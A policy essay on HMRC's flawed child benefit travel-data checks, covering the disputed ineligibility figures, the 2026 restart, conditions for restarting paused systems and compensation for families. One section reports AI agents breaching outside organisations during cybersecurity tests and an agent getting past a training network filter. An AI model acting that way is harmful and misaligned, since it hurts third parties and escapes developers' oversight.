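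HMRC could instead have restored every payment until it finished. An internal document from that month, described in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, forecast that 64% of cases would be ineligible. Even on that forecast, paying everyone would have cost about £2.3 million every four weeks, some of it recoverable. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

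The missing employment check, which drew much of the criticism, accounts for fewer than half of the wrongful suspensions. The check eventually cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible families. Most of the other 8,829 would probably have lost payments even with the check in place, because HMRC's policy was to suspend payments before questioning families. Repairing the selection of cases would have left most of the harm in place, whereas a month's notice before suspension would have prevented much of it.

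### Reconciling the counts

For months, estimates of the share of suspended families who were ineligible differed widely. Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks* reports that HMRC said in the autumn it was "confident that the majority" of suspensions were correct. Critics later cited an ineligible share of about 4%. The National Audit Office then reported 38%, compared with 54% in the pilot.

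| Count | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Ineligible share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | 4% |
| November 2025, as later revised | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 4% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The first row comes from *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson. The other rows come from a letter by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

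The 4% figure counts every open case as eligible. Parents who still lived in Britain had a strong reason to reply quickly, while those who had left often didn't reply at all, and HMRC had to wait for deadlines to pass before ending their claims. By the end of December, HMRC had decided 93% of the cases it eventually found eligible but only 10% of those it found ineligible. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that about 5,600 people had still not responded in January, and HMRC presumed they had left the country.

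Open cases can explain only part of the difference. If 14,994 families had been eligible in November, at most 8,800 (37%) could have been ineligible. The final figure is higher, so the first count must have been wrong as well as incomplete. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had mistakenly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened.

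The National Audit Office's 38% and HMRC's April figure of 40% differ only because the two bodies classified 507 cases differently. The NAO counted these cases as unresolved because HMRC had found them ineligible and then reopened them. Adding them to the NAO's 9,010 ineligible cases gives 9,517, which matches HMRC's rounded April figure of 9,500.

The final figure may still include eligible people, because HMRC ends the claim of anyone who doesn't reply. Its monthly figures don't separate these people from those it knows have emigrated. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings against them, according to The Detail.

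The pilot's 54% and the rollout's 38% are harder to reconcile. Both are shares of all the matches HMRC investigated, including people cleared by the payroll check, so different denominators don't explain the gap. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. The simplified payroll check also cleared more matches, 22% compared with 13% under the stricter version. Excluding everyone the check cleared narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 12 (61% in the pilot and 49% in the rollout).

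The remaining gap may mean that phone confirmations let some ineligible families keep their benefit, or that the longer look-back period made the travel data worse at finding ineligible families. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. HMRC could find out more by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by phone.

Northern Ireland contributed little to the overall gap, although its residents fared worst. Many had flown out of the United Kingdom and come home via Dublin and the land border, so the Home Office had no record of their return. Of 826 Northern Irish families in the rollout, 744 were eligible. Removing them all would raise the ineligible share by only about one point.

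A senior HMRC official, Jonathan Athow, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is unconvincing, because comparing the regions would have revealed the problem even with so few cases. If 90% of them were eligible, as in the rollout, there would have been 126 eligible families, compared with about 64 expected from the pilot's average.

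### The restart in March 2026

HMRC restarted with 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the payroll check to the start of the process and added ferry and rail records to the airline data. Families now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything, and another month before it made a final decision. They needed two kinds of evidence instead of four. A separate team checked every case.

HMRC also narrowed the scheme's scope, and did it well. It excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. At first it also excluded all other travellers from Northern Ireland, but it restored them in April because they were about as likely to be ineligible as people elsewhere in the UK.

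Four months was a reasonable length for the halt. HMRC had set aside about 14,700 uninvestigated matches. If 38% of the matched families were ineligible, waiting cost about £3.5 million in payments to them. HMRC used the time to redesign its forms and decide who was responsible for the scheme. The cap of 50 a week couldn't last, because clearing the 14,700 matches alone would have taken more than five years.

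HMRC doubled the cap in April, but by 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, at least twice as many as the caps would have allowed. It had closed only about 650. Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which is similar to the first rollout's figure when everyone the payroll check cleared is left out. The first rollout's overall figure of 39% isn't comparable, because HMRC now removes people with jobs before it opens an enquiry. With 84% of the new cases still open, the early result may be too low, as it was the first time.

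HMRC took a risk by expanding the scheme before it had the results, though a smaller one than in 2025, because families flagged by mistake can now reply before losing money. Its next plan deserves more caution. HMRC expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million it once forecast, and proposes to lengthen the look-back period again to recover some of the shortfall. This time it promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began. It should still test the change on a small number of cases, because nobody tested the last one.

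### When one failure is enough

HMRC could count its errors and pay back most of the money. A wide pause is easier to justify for failures that are too rare to measure reliably and that cause harm money can't repair.

Two American AI developers faced such failures in 2026. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

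OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

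In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It set no fixed length for the pause. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI will resume training when it is confident it has additional safeguards.

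One break-in shows that an agent can commit another, and the harm is so large that even a small chance of a repeat can justify pausing training. The immediate burden of a pause falls mainly on the developer. If a benefits agency stopped making payments, it would hurt claimants instead, but it could stop opening fraud enquiries without hurting them.

The condition for restarting is the weak point, because the company decides for itself when it is confident enough and has a commercial reason to decide soon. A restart would be more reassuring if outside testers first recreated the conditions in which the agents escaped and checked that the new safeguards worked.

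### Conditions for restarting

An agency should write down its conditions for restarting a system on the day it pauses it, before a backlog or a savings target creates pressure to restart. The first condition is that someone outside the team has tested the repair. The test should include old cases the system got right as well as those it got wrong, because a change that clears everybody would pass a test made only of wrongful suspensions. HMRC could try each new check on its nearly 24,000 closed cases and count how many eligible families the check would spare and how many ineligible ones it would let through.

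The agency also needs staff who can run the repaired process. HMRC dropped its employment check because the staff it had planned for weren't there, and the National Audit Office recommends reassessing the risks, costs and benefits whenever that happens. One named official should have to approve the restart and any later change, because an internal audit found that nobody had overall responsibility for the first rollout.

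A third condition is that the agency can measure the harm that caused the pause. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume, so it can't show precisely how much faster it now restores them.

The restart should be small enough to limit the damage from a second mistake, and the agency should group the results by the week each case began. It can then raise the weekly cap once nearly all the cases from the first few weeks have closed, which avoids the problem with the 4% figure. Four weeks at 50 cases a week gives 200 cases, enough to estimate the ineligible share to within about seven percentage points.

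If the agency can't meet its conditions by a fixed date, it should withdraw the system instead of extending the pause indefinitely. It should withdraw sooner if no repair could make the method lawful, as with Robodebt's income averaging, or if the repaired system would do no better than the fallback process. Neither reason applied to HMRC's use of travel data, which had a lawful basis and helped it find thousands of ineligible claims that it had struggled to find by other means.

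### Redress for past decisions

Repairing a model improves its later decisions, but it doesn't return money that was wrongly taken. Somebody still has to find the people the old version harmed and correct each case.

Finding the people affected by an error can take much longer than repairing it. WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* describes an error in carer's allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone. Flawed official guidance, not an algorithm, led the DWP to wrongly record that 26,000 carers had been overpaid. Finding them means reviewing 200,000 cases over about two years. An agency can shorten such a search by recording which version of the rules or software produced each decision.

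HMRC automatically resumed payments to the 5,327 people it had cleared and backdated payments to everyone it found eligible. But claimants had to ask for compensation for distress or financial loss and show what they had suffered. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in such compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC noted that this was relatively low, but the figure reflects who applied more than who was harmed. A flat £50 for every eligible family would have cost about £700,000, or just over 1% of the savings, without requiring anyone to apply.

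Serious losses need individual assessment, and people may not trust an assessment by the agency that caused the loss. In the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), MPs call for an independent body to run all of Britain's government compensation schemes. In the committee's survey, 76% of respondents said claiming had been distressing or retraumatising. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but an agency still has an interest in finding that it did little harm. For small, uniform losses, an outside body would probably add delay, so an automatic payment from the agency is better.

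People who never replied are the most likely to miss out. HMRC ended their benefit for that reason, so it won't learn of a mistake through a phone call or complaint. If the law allows, it could check a random sample of them against school and medical records, and write again with the shorter form to any who still seem to live in Britain.
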